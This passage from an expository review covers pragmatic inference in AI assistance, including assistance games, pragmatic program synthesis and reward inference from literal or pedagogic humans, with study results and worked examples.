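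The model that used both terms was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% using only the action term and 57.8% using only the reward term. Guessing would give about 33%, and knowing three of the eight preferences exactly would give 60.2%. The reward term helped most after the first few requests, because people tended to mention their strongest preferences. The action term became more useful later, since each new flight gave information about all the features, including those nobody mentioned.

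### Assistants for larger tasks

These are early results in small environments, with a few recipes, two shapes or a handful of features. Exact solutions quickly become impractical as the number of goals and actions grows. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

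Their system adapts AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions and choose among them. A standard reinforcement-learning method had to learn to infer the goal and act on it at the same time, and it produced assistants that built little or nothing.

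The assistant also needs a model of the person it is helping. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, using 18 recorded sessions with five people. Two models that aimed only to maximise reward, one of them close to the softmax rule, predicted people's actions poorly and built houses much faster than people did. Assistants trained with these two models performed worst. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation of the recorded players with planning.

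They tested the resulting assistant on 1,000 houses with this simulated human and compared it with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper.

| Who helped | Share of the house finished | Building actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | 245 | – |
| Assistant trained by imitation | 90% | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 93% | 179 | 26% |

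Sixteen people then built houses with each assistant and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if someone removed a block from a wall that was too high, it could work out the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

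This is good evidence that an assistant can infer complicated goals from what people do, but weaker evidence for pragmatic inference as Fisac and colleagues describe it. The assistant learned to respond to a fixed model of human builders, and the researchers did not test whether people chose their actions to teach it.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating a conversation with a language model as an assistance game in which the actions are messages. An assistant unsure what the user wants would then have a reason to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops such a game, in which goals are sentences in ordinary language and the assistant has a model of how users with different goals would behave. The simulated users differ from this model to make the test more realistic.

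*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to ask users about details missing from their requests. The model's reward depends on how well its final answer serves the user's hidden preferences. Another language model plays the user, who may be patient or tolerate only a limited number of questions.

An assistant that watches someone work also has to decide when it knows enough to help. *MindZero* (2026) tests this in a grid world where a person wants to bring together two blocks of particular colours, and scores the assistant by how much it speeds her up. If the assistant waits until her goal is obvious, it saves her little time, but if it commits too early to the wrong blocks, it can slow her down considerably.

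The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) doesn't infer the person's goal. It writes only text to which a language model assigns high probability, such as routine code, and stops where the person has a real decision to make. This avoids mistakes about the goal, but the assistant can't help with choices that depend on it.

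## Computing the inference when there are many possible programs

The owner's three photographs and three possible wishes fit in a table with nine cells. With many possible examples and hypotheses, the table grows so large that rebalancing it takes too long. Ouyang and Frank avoided this problem by giving their pragmatic program only three candidate rules at a time.

Researchers have worked with larger tables mainly in programming by example, where a user supplies some inputs with the outputs she wants, and software called a synthesiser finds a program that produces them. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel. Given the input "Gordon Freeman" and the output "G", FlashFill infers the program "take the first letter of the first word" and applies it to the rest of the spreadsheet. *When Redundancy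 Matters* (Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a language that can express any computation, the examples that identify a program usually take up less space than the program itself.

If a user turns "Richard Feynman" into "Mr Feynman", a program that always prints "Mr Feynman" is technically correct. Designers have usually dealt with this by building in preferences, such as one against fixed text. One system with that preference copied the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", and so turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram". Pu and colleagues wanted to use the RSA equations to derive the preferences from how people choose examples.

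### Choosing one example at a time

They illustrate their method with a row of four squares. The user has in mind one of the ten possible unbroken runs of filled squares. With each example, she shows the synthesiser whether a particular square is filled. If she shows that the second square is filled, and then that the third is, four runs fit both examples.

| Run of filled squares | Literal synthesiser | Pragmatic synthesiser |
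|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 25% | 31% |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 28% |
| 2 to 4 | 25% | 21% |
| 1 to 4 | 25% | 19% |

A user who wanted all four squares could have shown the first and last, which would have ruled out every other run. Her choice of the middle two is therefore evidence that she didn't want all four.

The pragmatic synthesiser assumes that she picks her examples one at a time. Her probability of picking a given first example is proportional to how likely a literal synthesiser would be to guess her run after seeing it. She picks the second in the same way, given the first. If she wants squares 2 to 3, she could start with any of four true examples, all equally good, so she starts with the second square with probability 0.25. She then shows the third square with probability 0.3, which gives the sequence a probability of 0.075. Repeating this for the other three runs and dividing each result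 by their total gives the right-hand column.

Choosing examples one at a time takes much less computation when there are more examples. In the main test, each program draws a pattern of chickens, pigs and pebbles on a seven-by-seven grid, and an example shows what is on one square. To pick the best set of three examples, the simulated user would have to compare 18,424 sets. When picking them one at a time, the simulated user compares 49 examples, then 48, then 47.

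The table still has 17,976 programs and 343 possible examples, or about six million cells. Pu and colleagues stored in advance which programs fit each example and which examples fit each program, so the computer could skip the cells containing zero.

They then asked 48 people to convey ten patterns to each of two robots, one literal and one pragmatic. The robot showed its best guess after each symbol a participant placed. People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot, and 77% found it easier to work with. Some explained that they could mark just the corners of a pattern for the pragmatic robot, much as teachers did in the rectangle game, but had to add pebbles around the outside for the literal one to show where the pattern stopped.

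The literal robot was easy to beat because it had no preference among the patterns that fitted. Pu and colleagues also tried a hand-made rule that favoured patterns with fewer animals. A simulated pragmatic user needed 3.8 symbols on average with this rule and 3.3 with the pragmatic synthesiser, so a sensible fixed preference did nearly as well as the full calculation.

### Succeeding without negative examples

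*The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023) applied the method to regular expressions for strings of 0s and 1s. Each of 30 participants tried to convey four expressions to a literal synthesiser and to a pragmatic one. Half the participants could give only matching strings, and the other half could also give non-matching ones.

| Examples allowed | Successes with the literal synthesiser | Successes with the pragmatic synthesiser |
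|---|---|---|
| Matches only | 29 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Matches and non-matches | 58 of 60 | 59 of 60 |

The expression "any string of 0s and 1s" fits every match, so a literal synthesiser can't rule it out from matches alone. Non-matches can rule it out, as near misses do. A pragmatic synthesiser can reject it without non-matches, because a user who would accept any string had many others to choose from, so was less likely to give these particular ones.

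When people could give non-matches, the pragmatic synthesiser no longer had a clear advantage in successes, but people still needed fewer examples with it. Participants gave it a median of two examples per task, compared with five for the literal one, and the difference was significant whether or not they could give non-matches. Most also found it less mentally demanding. As in the grid study, the comparison favoured the pragmatic synthesiser, because the literal one chose at random among the expressions that fitted. The researchers could not use the common rule of preferring the shortest program because "any string" is the shortest expression and would always have been chosen.

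To keep the pragmatic synthesiser fast enough for live use, Vaithilingam and colleagues limited it to 350 expressions.

### Replacing the table with a ranking

One way to handle more programs is to split each one into parts. Vaduguru and colleagues tried this in 2022 with the grid patterns. They treated the left edge, right edge, colours and so on as separate choices, each with its own small table.

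The row of four squares shows when guessing the start and end of the run separately works. If the user's only example is that the first square is empty, the start and the end could each be the second, third or fourth square. Separate guesses might then produce a run that starts at the fourth square and ends at the second. Once the user has shown that the second and third squares are filled, every remaining start can be paired with every remaining end, so separate guesses always give a valid run. Well-chosen examples therefore make the shortcut more accurate.

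On the examples people had given in the grid study, the shortcut's literal version did better than the exact literal synthesiser, but its pragmatic version did worse than the exact pragmatic one. The researchers suspect that people had adapted their examples to the exact synthesiser as they used it.

*Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, by Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024, first appeared in 2023), instead does the slow calculation before anyone uses the synthesiser. A simulated user picks examples for each program, and exact RSA ranks the programs that fit them. The computer then merges these rankings into a single order, either by starting with a random order and swapping pairs that RSA ranks the other way, or by training a small neural network to score programs. When a real user gives examples, the synthesiser discards every program that doesn't fit them and returns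 the highest-ranked one left.

The examples now serve only to rule programs out, which seems to throw away the inference about why the user chose them. But Pu and colleagues proved that for a single example, some global ranking always reproduces RSA's order exactly. RSA only rescales the table's rows and columns, so after any number of steps the learner's belief is

belief = fit × row factor × column factor

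where fit is 1 or 0. A single example picks out one row. All the hypotheses that fit it share the same row factor, so only their column factors can put one above another.

In the cup example, one round of reasoning gives column factors of 3/4 for "red", 3/4 for "on the tray" and 3 for "both". The pragmatic robot therefore ranks "both" first whenever it fits the photograph. A literal robot with priors of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 would reach the same beliefs as the pragmatic robot, whichever photograph it saw.

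Pu and colleagues suggest that people may likewise use a ranking they have built up over time, without reasoning afresh about each speaker. An experiment with one example and a fixed choice set could not distinguish these possibilities, but one that changed the choice set could, because the column factors depend on it. For example, a robot with a fixed ranking would still prefer "both" after learning that its owner has no blue cup.

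A single ranking of programs may not be enough when the user gives several examples. In the row of four squares, the pragmatic synthesiser preferred squares 1 to 3 over squares 2 to 4 when the user showed the second square and then the third. If she shows the third and then the second, it prefers squares 2 to 4, so no single ranking can match both preferences.

To measure how much this matters, the researchers replayed the examples that people gave the exact pragmatic synthesisers in the two earlier studies.

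| Synthesiser | Grid patterns identified | Regular expressions identified |
|---|---|---|
| Exact RSA | 92% | 82% |
| Ranking from a neural network | 87% | 28% |
| Ranking from swapping pairs | 50% | 68% |
| Literal | 15% | 13% |

The rankings were more than 100 times faster than exact RSA and took about as long as the literal synthesiser. A different ranking came fairly close to exact RSA in each domain. The researchers think the network did better on the grid because it had many more programs to learn from there. Rankings can probably do better than the replay suggests, since people had chosen these examples while watching a different synthesiser's guesses.

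In a live test, eight people used the swapping method with 3,500 regular expressions, too many for exact RSA to handle at conversational speed. They succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 66% for the literal synthesiser.

### Training on well-chosen examples

The ranking method still has to run exact RSA once, which is impossible when nobody can list all the programs. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) avoids exact RSA with a method called PraX. It uses two neural networks, a speaker that produces examples for a program and a listener that guesses a program from examples. Both first learn from randomly chosen examples.

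For each new training program, the speaker proposes possible next examples, and the listener proposes other programs that the examples so far might suggest. The computer applies RSA to a small table of these proposals. It keeps the example that best singles out the training program, then repeats the process to choose the next one. The speaker and listener networks then train on the finished sets of examples. After each round, the speaker gives more informative examples and the listener interprets them better. Five rounds with 1,024 programs each worked better than one round with the same total number of programs.

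Eleven people then tested the listener on regular expressions modelled on questions programmers ask online. They could give up to ten examples for each expression.

| How the synthesiser was trained | Expressions attempted | Correct within ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 109 | 43% |
| Random examples, then examples for 400 expressions written by people | 113 | 59% |
| Random examples, then PraX | 118 | 66% |

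PraX raised accuracy by 22.8 percentage points over training on random examples alone. That comparison used 227 of the 340 test expressions, because the rest were assigned to a synthesiser trained on people's examples. PraX also scored higher than that synthesiser, but the difference could easily be chance, and Vaduguru and colleagues claim only that PraX did as well. It did so without training on any human examples, though the researchers used people's examples for 40 expressions to choose which round's model to keep.

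In one case, a participant gave a 4 followed by a long row of As. The synthesiser trained on random examples returned "a 4 and at least one A", while the PraX version correctly returned "at least two". Vaduguru and colleagues explain that a user who would accept a single A would have shown one. The PraX synthesiser makes such inferences without building an RSA table during use, because it was trained on examples that RSA selected.

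*Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) extends this line of work to code written by large language models.

### Language models as teachers

A language model can also choose what to teach. In April 2026, Harootonian and colleagues tested twelve models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the network task they had given to people. The learner collects points from the circles along a route, and the teacher then reveals one link.

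In an example from the instructions, the learner finishes at a circle worth one point, although her previous circle had a link to one worth three. She would have taken that link if she had known about it, so a Bayes-optimal teacher infers that she doesn't know about it. Revealing the link raises her score from four points to six.

This account best described the choices of most models. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, showed more of a mixture of strategies, as people do. Most models also had difficulty with the same networks as people.

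In the example above, the simple rule "reveal the link whose two circles are worth the most" picks the same link as the Bayes-optimal teacher. The researchers therefore included networks where this rule gives poor advice, and the Bayes-optimal account still fitted the models' behavior better. But they caution that a model might have learned a complicated shortcut that imitates this reasoning without representing what the learner knows.

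They also tried scaffolding prompts, which add a preparatory step to the practice rounds. For one, the teacher had to mark three links that the learner probably didn't know. This step had improved people's teaching, even after the prompts stopped. The models marked sensible links, but their later choices did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse. A prompt to mark the links with the largest rewards also lowered several models' scores. Models that already teach well have little to gain from such prompts, but the lower scores suggest the extra step can also distract them.

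Revealing a link is a different task from choosing examples of a concept, and a model that does one well may not do the other well. *TeachBench* (2026) gave models a syllabus to teach, with or without example problems. Models given the problems tended to drift from the syllabus into explaining examples and correcting the student's mistakes. The study concludes that the models lack robust strategies for fitting examples into a lesson.

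### Language models as readers of chosen examples

In few-shot prompting, people put a few worked examples in a prompt to show a language model what they want, and they usually choose these examples with some care. No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether models take into account that the examples were chosen carefully. A direct test would give a model the same examples but describe them either as picked by a teacher or as drawn at random, as Shafto and colleagues did with their cards of lines.

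Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini between one and four numbers and asked which other numbers up to 100 belonged to the same concept. They then compared its answers with two Bayesian models, one that used the size principle and one that checked only whether the examples fitted. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible), the size-principle model scored 0.56 and the other 0.65. So o1-mini's answers looked more like those of a learner who assumes strong sampling, although neither model fitted well. The size-principle model did not fit people's answers better than the other model did (0.36 against 0.33).

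When shown a single number, o1-mini rarely accepted any others, whereas people extended the concept to nearby numbers or to a rule such as "multiples of five". The model that best matched o1-mini (0.42) had no prior and chose the hypothesis that made the examples most likely. For the number 15, that hypothesis is "15 and nothing else". Xu and Tenenbaum predicted that a learner who applies the size principle without favouring natural concepts would fail to generalise in this way. But Bazigaran and Sohn did not vary how the examples were chosen, so their results don't show whether o1-mini would respond to a teacher's intentions.

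*Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on records of interactions between novices and experts. The records helped more when they clearly indicated whether a novice or an expert had produced each part.

Anyone choosing examples for a language model also has to consider whether the model can check them correctly. In *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) imagine teaching the concept "ends in 7" to a learner who might think it means "prime". Giving 27 as an example should rule out "prime", but not if the learner mistakes 27 for a prime. It would be safer to say that 13 is not an example, since almost everyone recognises 13 as prime.

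Telle and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-nano, a small model, set to reason as little as possible. The concepts were multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and each lesson was a single number divisible by only one of the five. They first measured how often the model made mistakes when checking each number against each divisor. When the lesson was a number it checked reliably, the model inferred the wrong concept less than 10% of the time, and often never. When numbers were chosen without regard to these mistakes, the error rate could exceed 50% and sometimes reached 100%. Stronger models make almost no mistakes on such small divisions, so testing the same effect in them would require concepts that are harder to check.

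## When the learner assumes the wrong kind of teacher

A pragmatic robot draws conclusions from the owner's choice of photograph, which is sound only if she chose it with the robot in mind. Suppose she instead photographs a scene at random from those that satisfy her wish, as under strong sampling. With the same three scenes as before (the red cup on the tray, the blue cup on the tray and the red cup on the shelf), she photographs the red cup on the tray half the time if she cares about only one feature, and always if she cares about both.

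With equal priors, the correct probability of "both" after that photograph is one-half. A pragmatic robot that reasons for one round assigns it a probability of two-thirds. A robot that reasons to the limit is certain of "both" but is right only half the time.

The robot's best guess is "both" in all three cases, so the wrong assumption does no harm if the robot only has to name the most likely wish. But the assumption can make the robot overconfident, so that it goes ahead when it should have asked. If the robot is certain, it also can't recover from its mistake. Suppose the owner adds a photograph of the blue cup on the tray. The only wish that fits both photographs is "on the tray", but the certain robot has already given that wish a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise it.

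### Four pairings of owner and robot

To measure the harm from false confidence, suppose the owner gets a payoff of 1 if the robot acts on the right reading and 0 if it acts on a wrong one. The robot can also ask her what she meant, which always settles the matter but is a nuisance, so the payoff is 0.6. A literal robot, meaning here one that assumes the owner photographs any suitable scene, is only 50% sure of "both" when it sees the red cup on the tray, so it asks. A pragmatic robot is 67% sure, so it acts without asking. The table gives the average payoff when each robot works with each kind of owner.

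| | Owner photographs any suitable scene | Owner chooses photographs to teach |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Pragmatic robot | 0.67 | 0.83 |

For instance, an owner who isn't teaching sends the ambiguous photograph in two-thirds of her requests. The pragmatic robot interprets half of those requests correctly and all of the rest, so its average accuracy is 0.67.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that these four payoffs come in the same order in any game where human and robot share a payoff U. Let H₀ be a literal human, who simply pursues her goal, and R₀ the robot that does best with her. H₁ is a pedagogic human, who adapts to R₀, and R₁ is the pragmatic robot that does best with H₁. Then

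U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best robot for H₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best robot for H₀.

This holds even if the human teaches imperfectly, as long as she does no worse with the literal robot than she would without trying to teach. The result does require each robot to respond perfectly to the kind of human it expects.

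With any given person, the better robot is the one that models that person correctly, as each column of the table shows. Milli and Dragan conclude that a literal robot is safer, because a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. But that comparison changes the person as well as the robot, and a designer can choose only the robot. The theorem does establish that the literal robot has the better worst case, which is a good reason to choose it if the designer has no idea who will use the robot and wants to limit the damage.

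### How likely teaching has to be

A designer who has some idea of how many people teach can do better than plan for the worst case. Let p be the probability that the human is pedagogic. The pragmatic robot gains G = U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀) if she is, and loses L = U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁) if she isn't. It is the better choice on average when pG > (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (G + L)

In the cup example, G is 0.033 and L is 0.067, so the pragmatic robot is better only if more than two-thirds of owners teach. That figure is very sensitive to the value of asking. If asking is worth 0.52 instead of 0.6, the break-even point falls to 15%, and if it is worth 0.65, it rises to 92%. The theorem doesn't fix the ratio of L to G, so a designer can't use it to decide which robot to build.

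Lazarski and Fernández Fisac disagree with Milli and Dragan's advice, and their block-building example shows how much can depend on the prior. In it, a literal robot always builds an L if it initially gives the second shape less than a one-third chance. Suppose that chance is 30% and the robot's estimate is correct. The literal robot then builds the right shape 70% of the time with any human. The pragmatic robot is always right with a perfectly pedagogic human. With a human who ignores the robot, it is right 65% of the time, because when she wants an L she starts with the misleading block half the time. Compared with the literal robot, it gains 30 percentage points with the first human and loses 5 with the second, so it is the better choice if more than one person in seven teaches.

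If the second shape has only a 10% chance, the literal robot is right 90% of the time. The pragmatic robot is right 100% of the time with people who teach and 55% of the time with people who don't, so about 78% of people have to teach before it matches the literal robot.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's argument is more about control than average success. Control matters most when people use the same robot repeatedly and can learn how it behaves. On a first encounter, average success is probably the better guide.

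### The test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on the coloured-tile demonstrations collected by Ho and colleagues, in which some people just crossed a grid and others tried to show a partner which colours were safe. They gave each demonstration to a literal robot and a pragmatic one, using the models of doing and showing that Ho and colleagues had fitted to the same people. A robot was correct if it assigned the highest probability to the true reward function out of eight possible ones.

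As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, but it means the pragmatic robot showed no advantage even in the conditions designed for it. When Milli and Dragan replaced the real people with simulated ones who exactly followed the model of showing, the pragmatic robot did better, as expected, so the problem was the difference between the model and real people.

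Some people who were told to teach may not really have done so. The model of doing fit better for 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the model of showing fit better for only 70.0% of those showing it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest just did the task, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

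They also tried letting each simulated person switch between the two models from step to step. Using the model of showing for half of the steps fitted the group's demonstrations best. When every simulated person did this, the pragmatic robot still identified 97% of the reward functions. But the best rate differed a lot between individuals, with some near 0% and others near 100%. When the simulation used each person's own rate, accuracy was again 90%.

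Individual variation can't be the whole explanation, because in the simulations a pragmatic robot at 90% would still beat the literal one, and with real people it did not. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the model in other ways that nobody has identified, and that the literal robot handles those better too. The study covered one task and one model of teaching, with about thirty people in each group. The result still casts some doubt on pragmatic inference, because the model came from researchers who had studied these same demonstrations.

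### A better prediction can give a worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried to fix this by giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people, but the robot got no better at identifying the reward function. The new model, the step-by-step mixture, predicted people's movements far better than either pure model. Adding even a 1% share of the other model to a pure model greatly improved the fit, probably because a pure model assigns almost no probability to some things that people do.

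They then proved, with a small numerical example, that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still lead to worse inferences about what someone wants. The cup photographs can illustrate the proof. Suppose an owner makes nine requests, wanting "red" in three and "on the tray" in six. The robot gives the two wishes equal priors and uses one of two models of her, A or B.

| She wants | She sends | Times | Chance of this photo under A | Under B | Belief in the right wish using A | Using B |
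|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red cup on the shelf | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Red | Red cup on the tray | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| On the tray | Red cup on the tray | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| On the tray | Blue cup on the tray | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the chances over all nine requests gives (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ for A and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ for B, so her behaviour is four times as probable under A. Multiplying the beliefs in the right wish gives (1/2)³ = 1/8 for A and (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27 for B, so B is better at inferring what she wants (about 0.148 against 0.125). The last exponent should be 2 because only two requests contribute that factor. The paper prints it as 3, which would give 8/81 and reverse the result, but its claim holds with the corrected exponent.

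Model A describes this owner perfectly, since its probabilities match how often she sent each photograph. It does worse only because the robot's prior is wrong. She wanted "on the tray" twice as often as "red", and B's error happens to compensate for that. With the right prior, A would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and B would score 16/125 (0.128).

The general point still holds as long as neither model is perfect. A model that is wrong about which side of the tray the owner stands on will predict her photographs badly, but this won't distort the robot's inference about what she wants if her position doesn't depend on it. A model that gets her position right but is slightly wrong about how she chooses cups may predict the photographs better overall and still mislead the robot more. The robot's inference depends on how well the model captures the differences in behaviour between people who want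 different things.

### How far a small error can lead

No model of people will be exact, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward function or a disastrously wrong one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that either can happen.

To see the bad case, imagine a person who can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and a robot trying to learn whether she likes low or high settings. The robot's model of her is right except that it misses one quirk. If she likes low settings, she also greatly overvalues a tiny band at the very top of the dial. The band can be so narrow that her overall behaviour almost matches the model. But if the one setting the robot sees falls inside the band, the robot will conclude that she likes high settings. Hong and colleagues show that one can construct a quirk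 like this for any set of observations, as long as actions vary continuously. They consider it unlikely in practice, because the person's bias would have to fall on exactly the actions the robot observes.

For the good case, they assume that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising the reward for something makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make that action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption,

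E[‖θ̂ − θ‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[D(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)]

Here θ is the true set of reward parameters, θ̂ is the robot's estimate, and c measures how strongly log-concave the probabilities are. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts another, averaged over the situations the person encounters. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.04, the squared error averages at most 0.16, so a typical error is at most about 0.4. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the typical error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

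Refining the model lowers an upper bound on the error in the inferred reward, but the error itself can still rise, as it does in Milli and Dragan's example. So this result doesn't show, as Hong and colleagues take it to, that refining the model will steadily improve the inferred reward. The assumption can also fail in ordinary situations, such as Hong and colleagues' three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

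They also derived bounds for two common biases, mistaken beliefs about how the world works and short-sightedness. Both bounds grow in proportion to the bias, but they can be too loose to be useful. For a grid like the ones in their experiments, with five actions, rewards up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound on the divergence is more than 1,000 for a person whose own discount factor is 0.9.

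The experiments are more reassuring. The researchers simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control over events or had not finished learning the task. In grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the robot's model of the person led to small errors in the reward it inferred. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. The robot inferred the reward more accurately as its model moved from perfect play towards this imitation. In each experiment, though, the robot had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad.

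Theoretical results for richer rewards are less encouraging. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly which departures from an assumed model keep the reward error below a given threshold, and concluded that very mild departures can cause very large errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that many models of behaviour are not robust to a wrong discount factor.

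Different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. For example, a payment for entering a room and a matching charge for leaving it can cancel out, so that the best route stays the same. Whether they cancel depends on how much the person discounts later rewards, so a robot that assumes the wrong discount factor will treat some reward functions as interchangeable when they aren't. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that only one reward function fits the data, which largely explains why their conclusion is more hopeful.

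### Biased people whom the robot understands

A person's bias need not hinder the robot's learning if the robot knows about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control, and gave the robot the correct model of each. With enough data, the robot learned more about the reward from biased people than from perfectly rational ones, for at least one strength of every bias except the one affecting how people perceive gains and losses.

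In a driving simulation, the robot had to work out how much a driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her preference, so the robot learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if she didn't care much about speed but swerved off the road to overtake if she did. Her behavior gave the robot about half of the information it needed to identify her preferences.

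Random mistakes can help for a similar reason. Someone who never errs always picks the better of two cups, so her choices don't show how much better she thinks it is. Under the softmax rule with β at 1, a person picks the better cup 73% of the time if it is worth one point more to her and 88% of the time if it is worth two. Chan and colleagues proved that in some tasks noisy choices reveal the reward completely while perfectly rational ones reveal nothing.

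The robot can also make serious mistakes if it misunderstands the bias. A short-sighted person may take a nearby reward because she hasn't considered a larger one further off. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational will conclude that the distant reward isn't much better. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, treating biased people as noisily rational sometimes left the robot worse off than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior.

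However, knowing that someone was short-sighted, but not by how much, was often enough for the robot to beat the standard assumption. Modelling the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a fixed planning horizon instead of heavy discounting, was often enough too. This suggests that a robot might benefit from knowing roughly how a person teaches, even if it can't predict their choices precisely. But each simulated person had a single bias that followed a formula, whereas real people have several at once.

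### Working out how someone teaches

A robot that knows what proportion of owners teach should average the literal and pedagogic likelihoods, weighted by how common each kind of owner is, rather than assume all owners are the same kind. If half the owners are of each kind, its belief in "both" after the red cup on the tray would be 57%. No other belief does better on average, provided every owner is one kind or the other.

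Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, go further and have the robot learn about each person as it works with her:

P(θ, φ | u) ∝ P(u | θ, φ) × P(θ, φ)

Here θ is what the teacher wants, φ is how she teaches and u is what she does. The robot updates its beliefs about θ and φ together.

Suppose the owner has sent four photographs when she cared about only one feature, and the robot found out afterwards what she had meant. Three showed the red cup on the tray, which is ambiguous, and the fourth was unambiguous. When only one feature matters, an owner who isn't teaching sends the ambiguous photograph half the time, and one who is teaching sends it a quarter of the time. If the robot began undecided, the odds that she isn't teaching are now 2 × 2 × 2 × 2/3, or about 5 to 1. The next time she sends the red cup on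 the tray, the robot should be only 52% confident that she cares about both features.

In Losey and O'Malley's example, a person points to one screw that counts as short, and a robot sorts ten others. Some people point to a short screw at random, and others tend to pick one near the dividing line, which is more informative. Over repeated rounds, simulated robots that learned each person's habit made fewer mistakes than robots that always assumed the same habit or the same mixture of habits. When 90% of people picked screws near the line but the robots initially expected only half to do so, a robot that never changed this expectation did worse than one that assumed everyone picked near the line, but a robot that kept updating its expectation soon did better than both.

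On the first round, however, it had no evidence to update on and did no better than the fixed mixture, so the method suits a household robot with one owner better than a machine used by strangers.

Losey and O'Malley also simulated people whose demonstrations leaned towards high-reward or low-reward areas of a grid. Learning each person's leaning worked better than assuming an extreme one, even when some of the person's moves were random. They did not compare it with the usual assumption that people have no leaning, so the benefit over standard practice is unclear. Random moves are also a milder test than the tile experiment, where people seem to have departed systematically from both available models. A robot can't infer a way of teaching that isn't among the models it considers. Milli and Dragan's mixture failed on those people, but they used the same mixing rate for everyone, so they did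 not test whether learning about each person would help.

### Changing how people teach

Milli and Dragan suggest keeping the robot simple and making it easier for people to teach. The ranking supports this, since a literal robot does at least as well with a human who adapts to it as with one who doesn't.

To adapt, the human has to know what the robot already believes. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) studies a robot that learns to set a table from several members of a family. Each member knows only what she has taught the robot, so she may waste time teaching something it has already learned from someone else. In this system, a teacher builds two arrangements and marks the better one. Before her turn, the robot can show her its own pair of arrangements to convey what it has understood.

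Mirenzi and Admoni compare two ways for the robot to choose that pair. It can summarise its average belief, or it can track what the teacher probably thinks it knows and pick the pair that best corrects her. In simulations with four teachers taking turns, corrections restored some of the speed lost because the teachers couldn't see each other's lessons. Summaries helped only when there were few features to learn.

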